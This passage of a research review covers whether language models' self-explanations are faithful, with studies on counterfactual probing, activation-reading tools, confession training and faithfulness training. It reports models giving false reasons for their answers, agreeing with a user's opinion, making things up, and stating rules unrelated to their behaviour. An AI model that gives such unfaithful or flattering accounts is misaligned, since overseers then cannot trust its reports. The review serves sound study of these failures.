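Part of the general benefit may have little to do with the content of the explanations. When a model's answer stayed the same, predictors wrongly expected a change 17% to 39% of the time without an explanation, and 12% to 20% of the time with one. Mayne and colleagues count this as a real correction. But almost any sensible explanation might have this effect, which could be one reason borrowed explanations did so well.

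In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked people to predict a "robot's" answers to yes-or-no questions after small changes, such as replacing "a car" with "a sports car" in a question about whether a cheetah could outrun a car. Explanations improved the predictions of people as well as language models. A weaker language model improved by about 30 percentage points, but a stronger one improved by only 15 because it already predicted well without help. Explanations written after the answer helped slightly more than step-by-step reasoning. Mayne and colleagues found the same with Qwen models, whose explanations averaged 135 words and reasoning 722.

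A model that predicts another model's answers well may hardly use the explanation it is given. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the labels that text classifiers would give. The classifier was wrong in half of the test cases, so a predictor that always chose the correct label would score 50%. Predictors given only a description of the task and the names of the labels scored over 70% on several datasets. They must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes without any information about the classifier, apparently because the same cases were hard for both.

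Explanations could therefore add little. For the label "dentist", one method produced clues such as "teeth" and "D.D.S.", while another produced "Professor" and "Faculty". Both methods scored 71.2% on that set of occupations. When the researchers hid the label names, the best-scoring explanation was one that revealed the hidden name.

The clearest gains came on the hardest task, separating emotions such as anger and annoyance. A model with odd preferences should also suit these tests. Someone relying on common knowledge would expect the lettings model to favour high ceilings, so a true explanation could greatly improve their predictions.

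### Searching for strange answers

Most tests start from a question the researchers picked in advance. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) instead looked for strange answers and then tried to find out what caused them, using an automated system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits).

Researchers ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and sampled 30 responses to each. Claude Opus 4.6 read the responses and flagged unexpected behaviour. An agent then ran 5 to 15 experiments on each case, editing the prompt, sampling new responses and measuring how often the behaviour still occurred. A separate judge scored how well the experiments supported the agent's explanation. Each investigation cost about $1 to $2.

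In one case, the function randomNum(max, min) multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) gives whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma 3 27B usually gave the range as 2 to 9. The agent tested several possible causes of this error.

| Version of the prompt | Approximate rate of the mistake |
|---|---|
| Original names, "max" and "min" | 87% |
| Names changed to "a" and "b" | 3% |
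| Names changed to "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Only "min" changed, to "offset" | 7% |
| Only "max" changed, to "a" | 17% |
| Comment added to explain what the parameters do | 73% |
| Surrounding code removed | 93% |

The names misled Gemma, mostly when they appeared together. The results also rule out the surrounding code as the cause. A single edit, such as changing the names to "a" and "b", could not have shown all this.

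The system also found a reasoning model giving a false reason. When asked to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, Qwen3-8B always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, and its reasoning mentioned that the show was a big hit. The show was first on the list, and when the agent moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses. Like the people who chose between identical stockings, the model did not mention position in its reason.

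### Reading activations instead of the transcript

Karvonen and colleagues turned the experiments into claims that a particular edit would change a particular behaviour. They called a claim true if the edit had changed the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it had changed it by 15 or less. They removed claims whose cause was vague, whose edit changed several things at once, or whose result did not recur. The false claims were still plausible, because the agent had chosen to test them.

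Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the claims from the transcript, with or without one of three tools for reading the target model's activations. One tool answers questions about the activations, another describes them in words, and the third breaks them down into labelled features. Each score is the chance that Opus rated a random true claim as more likely to be true than a random false one.

| What Opus could use to judge claims about Gemma 3 27B | Score |
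|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 |
| Transcript and answers to its questions about activations | 0.810 |
| Transcript and descriptions of activations | 0.808 |
| Transcript and labelled features | 0.812 |

None of the tools helped. They didn't help GPT-5.5 either, and the descriptions lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 0.793 to 0.654.

The tools usually identified the relevant detail of the prompt and the behaviour, both of which a reader could already see in the transcript. But their descriptions explicitly stated that the detail caused the behaviour for only 3 of 479 true claims.

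The descriptions of Gemma's activations were sometimes misleading. In one case, Gemma looked up a streamer called "xqc", whom the user had never mentioned, because the name was the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. The descriptions mentioned many famous streamers, and Opus wrongly concluded that Gemma had thought of a celebrity and that changing the default would make no difference.

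Anthropic's reports on new models use such tools to support claims, for example that a model "knew its cleanup code was concealing misbehavior". A reader will take this to mean that the knowledge affected what the model did. In a summary on Anthropic's alignment blog, Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims of this kind in the reports as only suggestive.

The same kinds of tools have helped auditors find quirks that researchers deliberately trained into models. Narrow training often leaves a concept active where nothing in the prompt explains it, such as a secret word that the model has learned to hide. The cause of an everyday mistake is usually a detail of the prompt, so an auditor learns little from finding it in the activations. The lettings model presents the same difficulty, because every listing mentions ceiling heights. An auditor might learn more by checking whether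 the concept of low ceilings is active during a conversation about something else.

### Training models to predict themselves

Karvonen and colleagues also used the experiments to train two models to predict their own behaviour. They showed each model one of its own transcripts with a proposed edit, and trained it to say whether the edit would change its behaviour. Opus investigated the smaller model, Qwen3-8B, while the larger one, Qwen3.5-397B, investigated itself and so could not simply have learned from a stronger investigator.

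The next test used hints, which the training had not targeted. In some prompts, the user gave an opinion on a story before asking for a moral verdict. In others, an exam question came with a suggested answer, for example from a Stanford professor. The models had to say whether they would have answered differently without the hint.

| Who said that the hint mattered | Opinions: when it did | Opinions: when it didn't | Exams: when it did | Exams: when it didn't |
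|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 82% | 9% | 83% | 53% |
| Opus 4.8, about Qwen3-8B | 67% | 12% | 75% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B before training | 0% | 0% | 19% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B after training | 11% | 0% | 45% | 1% |
| Opus 4.8, about Qwen3.5-397B | 32% | 3% | 62% | 3% |

Both models improved, but the larger one's answers still denied most of the influence that opinions had on it. The exam results also need some caution, because the suggested answer was more likely to be correct when a hint made no difference. A model could therefore do fairly well by checking that answer, without any self-knowledge.

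On new investigations, the trained models predicted about as well as Opus did from the same transcripts. This held even for conversations from a different source, in which another AI had pressured the models to misbehave.

The models may not have been using any special knowledge of themselves. Karvonen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same data about Qwen3-8B that Qwen was trained on, and Llama predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did. Qwen also predicted Llama's behaviour as well as Llama did. Even if each model had clearly predicted itself better than the other model could, that would not have proved introspection. As Singh and colleagues point out, a model could internally work out the answer it would give and then identify the required property from that answer, without representing its own states.

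Training could also change the behaviour that the labels describe. This may be less of a problem than it seems, because *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that a model trained on fixed explanations can still explain its current behaviour better than its old behaviour. In one run, Karvonen and colleagues kept Qwen3-8B's ordinary behaviour almost unchanged during training, and its predictions did not improve.

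Yes-or-no predictions are of limited use because anyone who can propose an edit can usually test it directly. A model that could name a cause nobody had thought of would be more useful. Karvonen and colleagues therefore trained the same two models to write full explanations of their behaviour. In the hint tests, Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy in attributing answers to the hint rose from 59% to 68%, slightly above Opus's 64%. Qwen3-8B, however, learned to cite hints whether or not they had mattered. It almost never cited the user's opinion before training, but afterwards it did so in 84% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 82% of those where it hadn't.

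The researchers also gave the explanations from new investigations to other models and asked them to predict the effects of edits. Weak predictors improved, but strong ones got worse because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong. Before training, the explanations had made no difference.

Mayne and colleagues probably got positive results because they asked very different questions. Their question lists a patient's age and chest pain, which are familiar reasons for a diagnosis. Few readers would guess that a parameter name had caused an arithmetic mistake. The lettings model's preference falls between these cases, because the listing includes the ceiling heights but common knowledge suggests the opposite preference.

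### Consistency without truth

Another kind of test measures whether an explanation supports the model's answer more than it supports the alternative, and doesn't require editing the questions. *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness* (Zhao and Daumé, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4 explained why a hotel review was genuine and, separately, why it was fake. Both explanations cited the review's positive language, so neither shows why the model would choose one label over the other.

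Their measure, called PEX, compares the odds of an answer before and after the model reads the explanation:

PEX = log [p(answer | question, explanation) / p(alternative | question, explanation)] − log [p(answer | question) / p(alternative | question)]

With natural logarithms, an explanation that raises the probability of an answer from 50% to 88% scores about 2. Zhao and Daumé call an explanation consistent if it scores above 2. A negative score means the explanation made the answer less likely.

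The three models tested, Yi-1.5, Llama 2 and Mistral, are now old. They were fine-tuned on reviews labelled only "truthful" or "deceptive", so they learned answers without reasons, as the lettings model did, although these were correct answers to an ordinary task. Scores were negative for 62% of Yi-1.5's explanations, 75% of Llama 2's and 86% of Mistral's.

These figures may exaggerate the problem. Fine-tuning can make a model extremely confident, and the explanation appears in a prompt format that this training did not include. If the unfamiliar format lowers the probability of the answer from 99.9% to 99%, the score is about −2.3, even if the explanation is sensible. The scores did depend somewhat on the wording of the prompt, and correlations between versions ranged from about 0.2 to 0.6.

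Consistency still seems useful. When Zhao and Daumé trained the models to prefer high-scoring explanations, other models that learned from those explanations were 1.5 to 9.7 points better at reproducing the fine-tuned models' answers.

A consistent explanation can still be false. For example, an explanation that cites the quiet street could get a high PEX score because the street supports choosing Flat B, even though swapping the two flats' streets would not change the choice.

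Zhao and Daumé call consistency necessary for faithfulness, but a true explanation could still score poorly on it. For example, the listing already gives the ceiling heights, so repeating that Flat B has lower ceilings may hardly change the odds.

### A wrong reason that predicts well

Counterfactual tests have a similar weakness when two factors tend to occur together. Suppose almost every low-ceilinged flat on the lettings website is in an old building. "I prefer old buildings" would then predict the model's choices nearly as well as the true reason. Mayne and colleagues took their comparison cases from real data to avoid impossible patients and employees, but many factors also occur together in real data. Editing a listing to describe an old building with high ceilings can separate the two factors, but the resulting flat may be unlike any the model has seen.

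An explanation that remains accurate after every edit still describes only the model's behaviour, not the mechanism that produces it. "Flat B has lower ceilings" may correctly predict each choice without showing whether the model compares the two heights or scores each flat separately. Karvonen and colleagues explicitly limit their explanations to behaviour, excluding both the mechanism and the training data. Their experiments could reveal the lettings model's preference for low ceilings but not the 2,000 training examples that produced it.

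Most of these results also come from models that were not trained to give unusual answers. Mayne and colleagues leave open whether their findings would hold for a model with a motive to hide its reasons. Even without such a motive, a model like the lettings one might explain its answers less reliably because its preference is so uncommon.

A model fine-tuned to have an unusual preference, such as for low ceilings, would at least make the test more sensitive. Suppose that predictors get 50% of its choices right without an explanation. The true explanation, that it prefers low ceilings, might raise their accuracy to 95%, a normalized gain of 90%. A false explanation, that it prefers quiet streets, might lower it to 40%, a gain of −20%. This gap is much larger than the usual one on questions about heart disease, where readers can guess most of the answers without an explanation.

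## Training models to explain themselves

The lettings website could train its model to explain its choices as well as make them. It would need correct explanations to train on. Even if nobody knows the true cause in advance, a developer can produce these by running counterfactual tests and writing up each result as an explanation.

The shopping experiments and *Would This Change Your Answer?*, both described earlier, trained models to explain themselves. In the latter, two models learned to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour. Such training can also change a model's answers, so the model could end up giving accurate explanations of choices it no longer makes.

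### Old explanations and new answers

In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo and colleagues measured whether this happens. They mainly used Qwen3-8B, on three tasks.

| Task | What they removed from the prompt | The model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | A hint, such as "Hint: A" | A letter |
| Moral verdicts on Reddit stories | An instruction that presented the story as someone else's post | Whether the person was in the wrong |
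| Requests that a model might refuse | A description of the user, such as a sex education teacher | Comply or refuse |

They first ran the original model on each prompt with and without the removable part. If it answered A with the hint and B without it, the correct explanation was that its answer would change to B. They then fine-tuned the model to give these explanations when asked how its answer would change without the hint. The training minimized the sum of two terms, each averaged over its examples:

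loss = −log p(explanation | question) + λ · KL(original model's answers ‖ current answers)

The first term is small when the model gives the correct explanation a high probability. The second measures how far the model's ordinary answers have drifted from the original model's, and is zero if nothing has changed. If the original model gave A 80% and B 20%, and the current one gives each 50%, the drift is about 0.19. The constant λ sets how strongly training penalizes drift, and was 1 in the main experiments.

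Some answers changed anyway, so Guo and colleagues ran the trained model with and without the hints again to find out which explanations were now true. Suppose the lettings model had learned to say it would switch to Flat A if the listing left out the ceiling heights, but training has since made it choose Flat B either way. If it had only memorized its training explanations, it would still say it would switch.

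On the exam questions, the trained model's explanations matched its current behaviour about 88% of the time and the original model's behaviour 78.5% of the time. When the two behaviours differed, the explanations matched the current behaviour 79% of the time for exam questions, 82% for Reddit stories and 63% for refusals, although the training data described only the original model's behaviour. Without explanation training, the original model explained itself correctly only 14–18% of the time, even with examples in the prompt.

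Guo and colleagues tested whether the model had simply drifted towards behaviour that is easier for anyone to explain. They trained a fresh copy of Qwen on the model's new behaviour and the matching explanations. The copy explained the model's behaviour correctly only 78.5% of the time, less often than the model itself did, even though the model had been trained on outdated explanations.

### What keeps the explanations up to date

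When the researchers left out the drift term, the result reversed, and the model's explanations fitted its old behaviour better than its current behaviour. Its answers also changed far more during training. By the end, they matched the original model's, both with and without the hint, about 54% of the time, compared with about 86% when the term was included. Even a very weak drift term, with λ at 0.005, restored the effect.

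Guo and colleagues suspected that the explanations used in training have to stay mostly accurate as the model changes. They tested this by rewriting the explanations at every training step, so that a chosen share agreed with the model's current behaviour and the rest were wrong. With at least 70% agreement, the model learned to explain its current behaviour. With 60% or less, its explanations matched neither its current nor its old behaviour.

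The 70% figure is probably not a general threshold. It comes from one model on one task, trained at five times the usual learning rate because wrong explanations did little damage at the usual rate. Training Qwen on explanations from Llama 3.1 8B also worked, although they agreed with Qwen's own on only 53% of examples. Accuracy fell from 88% to 69%, but Qwen still explained itself better than it explained either source.

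Other results fit the hypothesis badly. Raising the learning rate made the model drift much further from its training explanations, yet increased the advantage for current behaviour. Models trained with small adapters never showed this advantage, even though they drifted less. A developer who trains only a small adapter to save money might therefore get a model that explains its earlier behaviour rather than its current behaviour.

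### Explaining answers learned elsewhere

An experiment by Guo and colleagues bears on whether explanation training on one subject helps a model explain answers it learned on another. They trained Qwen on explanations for exam questions while also training it on bare answers to nonsense questions. One nonsense question was which "microphase label" the "Lomar schema" gives a "sorvian crystal specimen", and the answer was "Tilmare-zi". The model could not have had an earlier opinion about this, and no training example explained a nonsense answer.

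The researchers then added hints to the nonsense questions and asked the model how its answers would change without them. It was right 90.5% of the time. A model that had the same explanation training but wasn't trained on the nonsense questions predicted these changes only at chance, so the explanations must have drawn on the newly learned answers.

On nonsense questions it had never seen, the model was right 79.8% of the time about whether its answer would change. But always predicting a change would have been right about 75% of the time. The model followed the hint when there was one, and its answers without a hint were spread almost evenly over the four letters, so the hint would match the model's own choice about one time in four.

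But a correct prediction also had to name the letter the model would have chosen. Someone who always predicted a change and guessed among the other three letters would be completely right only about 25% of the time. The original model, with examples to follow, named the right letter 23.8% of the time, mostly because it repeated the hint. So 79.8% is a real achievement, although it shows that the model can predict its own answer, not that it can report something it was taught.

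This seems to be the closest anyone has come to training a model to explain newly acquired answers. The model can report that it would have said "Tilmare-zi" without the hint, but it doesn't explain why it would have given that answer, and the only reason is the training examples. It may also find the letter by working out its answer again while ignoring the hint, as Singh and colleagues' objection to such tests suggests.

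The question format also makes the task easier. Each model learned one kind of question with fixed wording, and the question always named the part of the prompt to consider. In the lettings example, it would be "How would your choice change if the listing left out the ceiling heights?" If a user only asks "why?", the model has to identify the ceiling heights itself, and Guo and colleagues did not test this. They also did not test a model that learns its odd answers after its explanation training, as would happen if the website fine-tuned an assistant that already explained itself well.

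Explanation training was also tested in more realistic mixtures, with ordinary chat, with warm replies that made the model more inclined to agree with users, with general web text, and with blunt refusals. All four changed the model's behaviour on the task it was explaining, and its explanations changed to match. Performance on other tasks sometimes fell. The model trained on refusal explanations and web text lost about 5 points on school mathematics and nearly 7 on a test of truthfulness.

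### Where the answer and the explanation meet

A model's correct description of its behaviour might be only a learned label. Guo and colleagues therefore looked for a shared cause of the answers and the explanations. They used pairs of exam questions with the same hint, where removing the hint would change the model's answer to the first question but not the second. They copied the activations for one token in one layer from the first question to the second, and measured how far this moved the second question's answer and explanation towards those of the first question.

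They repeated this for many tokens and layers. Copies that changed the answer tended to change the explanation too, with a correlation of .89. The correlation was .53 for the model trained without the drift term and .20 for the original model, so explanation training seems to have made the answer and explanation depend on the same activations.

This is good evidence that the decision and the explanation are not two entirely separate habits, but it doesn't show that the explanation is based on the decision, because the hint could influence each independently. The researchers also compared the explanation with the answer the model would give without the hint. In that comparison, the correlation held when they copied activations in one direction but not in the other, and they could not explain why.

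### Confessing to a breach

OpenAI has trained a much larger model, GPT-5 Thinking, to report on itself in a different sense. According to the news article *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, Manas Joglekar, Jeremy Chen, Gabriel Wu and colleagues fine-tuned it to confess, when asked, to breaking instructions or policies. For part of the training, they rewarded its responses in the usual way, for qualities such as correctness and helpfulness. For the rest, they asked it to confess after responding. It had to list what its response should have done, assess how well it had done so, and note anything unclear about the requirements.

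Another model then rewarded the confession for being complete and accurate. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes this honesty reward as separate from the task reward, so admitting a failure should not reduce the confessing model's reward.

In 11 of the researchers' 12 evaluations, the model confessed at least half the time when it had misbehaved. The article gives more detail on five evaluations of whether the model made things up.

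| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Made something up | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not make anything up | 11% | 42.2% |

The model admitted to making something up about 93% of the time when it had done so and about 21% of the time when it hadn't. Roughly one in five of its admissions was false. These rates are approximate because the four figures used to calculate them add up to only 95.3%.

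A model's admission that it broke an instruction is easier to check than its explanation of why. A grader can compare the response with the instructions, but finding the cause requires changing the prompt and running the model again. Suppose a user asks the lettings model for the brighter flat, and it recommends a dark one with low ceilings. The model could confess fully by saying "I did not pick the brighter flat", without mentioning the ceilings, even if they influenced its choice. If the user had only asked for a recommendation, the model would have had nothing to confess, because it would not have broken an instruction.

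According to the article, models also won't report behaviour they don't recognise as wrong. The lettings model was trained on 2,000 examples that reward low ceilings, so it may have no information indicating that its preference for them is a fault.

*Split Personality Training* mentions a related method in which researchers trained models to admit factual mistakes. The models then also admitted to hidden objectives in adversarial tests. These admissions come closer to identifying causes, because a hidden objective can cause an answer, but they don't show that it caused any particular answer.

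### Reasoning that admits an influence

Explanation training can also target the reasoning a model writes before it answers. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) added cues to questions, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. They ran gpt-oss-120b on the questions with and without the cue. A second model, the simulator, read the reasoning gpt-oss-120b wrote with the cue and predicted its answer without the cue.

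If the simulator's prediction was right, the reasoning counted as faithful. If it was wrong, gpt-oss-120b tried up to ten times to rewrite its reasoning so that it stated the cue's influence and led the simulator to the right prediction. Hase and Potts then trained the model towards the faithful reasoning and away from the unfaithful reasoning. This training didn't discourage the model from following the professor, as long as its reasoning said that it had.

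In one question, a woman had eaten a donut that her husband was saving, and the user said they thought this was acceptable. Before training, the model noted the user's opinion in its reasoning but agreed that the act was acceptable on the grounds that it was minor. After training, the model wrote in its reasoning that the act was inconsiderate, then continued, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective."

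On a test of logical entailment, the share of cue-driven answers that the simulator detected rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. The improvement extended to cues the model had not seen in training. Because the admission comes before the answer, it may also have begun to influence the answer. In that case, training made the explanation true partly by changing how the model decides.

In an experiment with Qwen3-235B, the method helped much less when cues argued against an option, for example with a comment that marked it "INCORRECT answer, do not show to LLM". A score that combines hits and false alarms rose from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one. When Hase and Potts used closely related questions instead of cues, training improved the simulator's accuracy by only about 2 points. Training on one kind of test did not help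 with the other. A learned preference about ceilings is probably harder for a model to name than an easy influence such as a professor's opinion.

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, found that a model can learn to detect an influence on its answer without learning to mention it. They inserted single words into questions. For example, adding "secretly" to a sentence about Jordan staying late to finish a colleague's report might make a model decide that Jordan wanted the credit. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B to say whether such a word had changed their answer. The correlation between the models' reports and the truth rose from about zero to .54 for Llama and from .11 to .55 for Qwen.

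However, when asked to explain their answers, these models often said that the word had made no difference. Reinforcement learning that rewarded an explanation for mentioning the word only if the word had changed the answer worked better. The correlation between mentioning the word and being influenced by it reached .54 for Llama and .40 for Qwen. Cheah and colleagues also tested users' opinions, but they report identical scores for the two training methods in that test, which may be a copying error.

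This is a reason to be cautious about Guo's results. A lettings model could correctly predict that it would choose a different flat if the ceilings changed, and still give the quiet street as its reason when asked about its original choice.

### From one style of explanation to another

*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* examines how far explanation training carries over to other ways of asking. Doi and colleagues had two sizes of Tülu 2, an older open model, classify short texts. They hid each word in turn and recorded how much the probability of the model's answer dropped. They then based training explanations in three styles on the word with the largest drop.

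The table uses the sentence "I hate waking up early", which the model classifies as negative. The scores are for the larger model, tested on short social media posts. An explanation passed if the edit to the text that it implied changed the model's answer.

| Style | Training explanation | Passed before training | Passed after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the most important word | "hate" | 14% | 25.5% |
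| Cover the most important word | "I ____ waking up early" | 11% | 20.4% |
| Rewrite the text to reverse the answer | "I love waking up early" | 30.3% | 59.5% |

The scores are low partly because the test is strict. Removing one word often isn't enough to change an answer, and even the training explanations in the first two styles passed only about 30% of the time. Training also lowered the scores in a few combinations of model, task and style.

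Training in one style generally improved the others. A model trained only to name important words also became better at covering them and at rewriting sentences. All three styles depend on finding the same words, though, so this may not show much generalization. Transfer to new subjects was weaker. Learning to name words in the social media posts raised scores by 7.2 points on logical entailment and 4.4 points on news topics, while the other two styles mostly failed to transfer.

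### Rewarding agreement

Ordinary training scores each reply separately, so a model isn't penalized for describing itself plausibly in one conversation and behaving differently in another. As a more general remedy, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should score the description and the behavior together and reward agreement between them, which they call self-consistency.

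A developer can make a model's explanations match its behaviour by training it to change either one. If the lettings model falsely explains its choices as a preference for quiet streets, the website could train it to mention the ceilings instead, or make the explanation true by training it to choose flats on quiet streets.

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, tried this with 100 imaginary coins, each with its own bias. They trained a model to write out flips of every coin but told it the biases of only 50, then asked it for the others. For 40 of these, the biases it stated fitted its own flips with an R² of −0.23, where 1 is a perfect fit. This is worse than giving the average every time, which would score 0.

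So learning to state some biases did not teach the model to state the rest, unlike in the shopping experiments, where practice on some shoppers helped with others. The result also differs from the one with Guo's nonsense questions. One likely reason is that the answer to a nonsense question is a single letter, while a bias summarizes many random flips.

Next, the researchers rewarded each stated bias p by how probable it made the model's own flips. For a sequence with h heads and t tails, the score is:

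h log p + t log(1 − p)

The score is higher when the stated bias fits the flips better. With 70 heads and 30 tails, stating a bias of 0.7 scores −61.1 and stating 0.5 scores −69.3. Training on this score raised R² to 0.65. On ten coins left out of this training, R² rose from 0.24 to 0.64. A model trained on the true biases of the other 90 coins reached 0.62 on the same ten, so rewarding agreement worked about as well as supplying the correct explanations.

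### Convincing or correct

Such training may teach models to give convincing explanations rather than true ones. The other half of *Self-CTRL* gives this concern some support. Llama 3.1 8B described how it handled various kinds of request, and a jury of language models judged whether its responses matched the description. In early attempts, models often ended up saying that they followed the principle "be safe", which fits almost any response.

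The researchers then asked for more specific rules, and training made these much more accurate. They had Google's Gemini read the rules and write requests that the model should refuse according to them. The model refused 36% of these requests before training and 92% afterwards.

Some of the new rules were still irrelevant. One user asked for a company policy that gave an AI assistant final control over which projects to pursue, and the model wrote it. Its stated rule for requests about AI identity and control was that it would not explain how to hack credit card systems or describe methods of suicide. The jury gave the response and rule a perfect score, so the training had rewarded an explanation that was compatible with the response but had nothing to do with why the model wrote the policy.

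Several of the other studies included controls that partly answer the objection:

- Cheah and colleagues balanced their data so that half of the inserted words changed the answer. A model that always or never mentioned the word would score zero.
- Hase and Potts used a second simulator that saw the answers but not the reasoning. With cues, its accuracy hardly changed, so the gain came from the reasoning. With related questions, it improved on two of the four datasets, which means that the answers there had become easier to predict.
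- Doi and colleagues checked which words their model named. It chose words like "hate" and "not" for social media posts but "Iraq" and "Google" for news, so it had not learned a fixed list.

Guo's comparison of old and current behaviour is the most direct answer to the concern that models learn only to sound right. When the two behaviours differ, "my answer would change" and "my answer would not change" sound equally convincing, but training had rewarded the statement that was no longer true. A model that had learned only to sound right would not be expected to favour the one that was currently true. Cheah and colleagues acknowledge that their own training labels may have become outdated in the same way, but they did not measure by how much.

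All these methods score explanations against behaviour. *Position* concedes that the risk grows when people score the explanations, because plausible rationales easily persuade them, and recommends using human feedback sparingly. If the lettings website's staff rewarded the most sensible-sounding explanations, they would teach the model to praise the quiet street.
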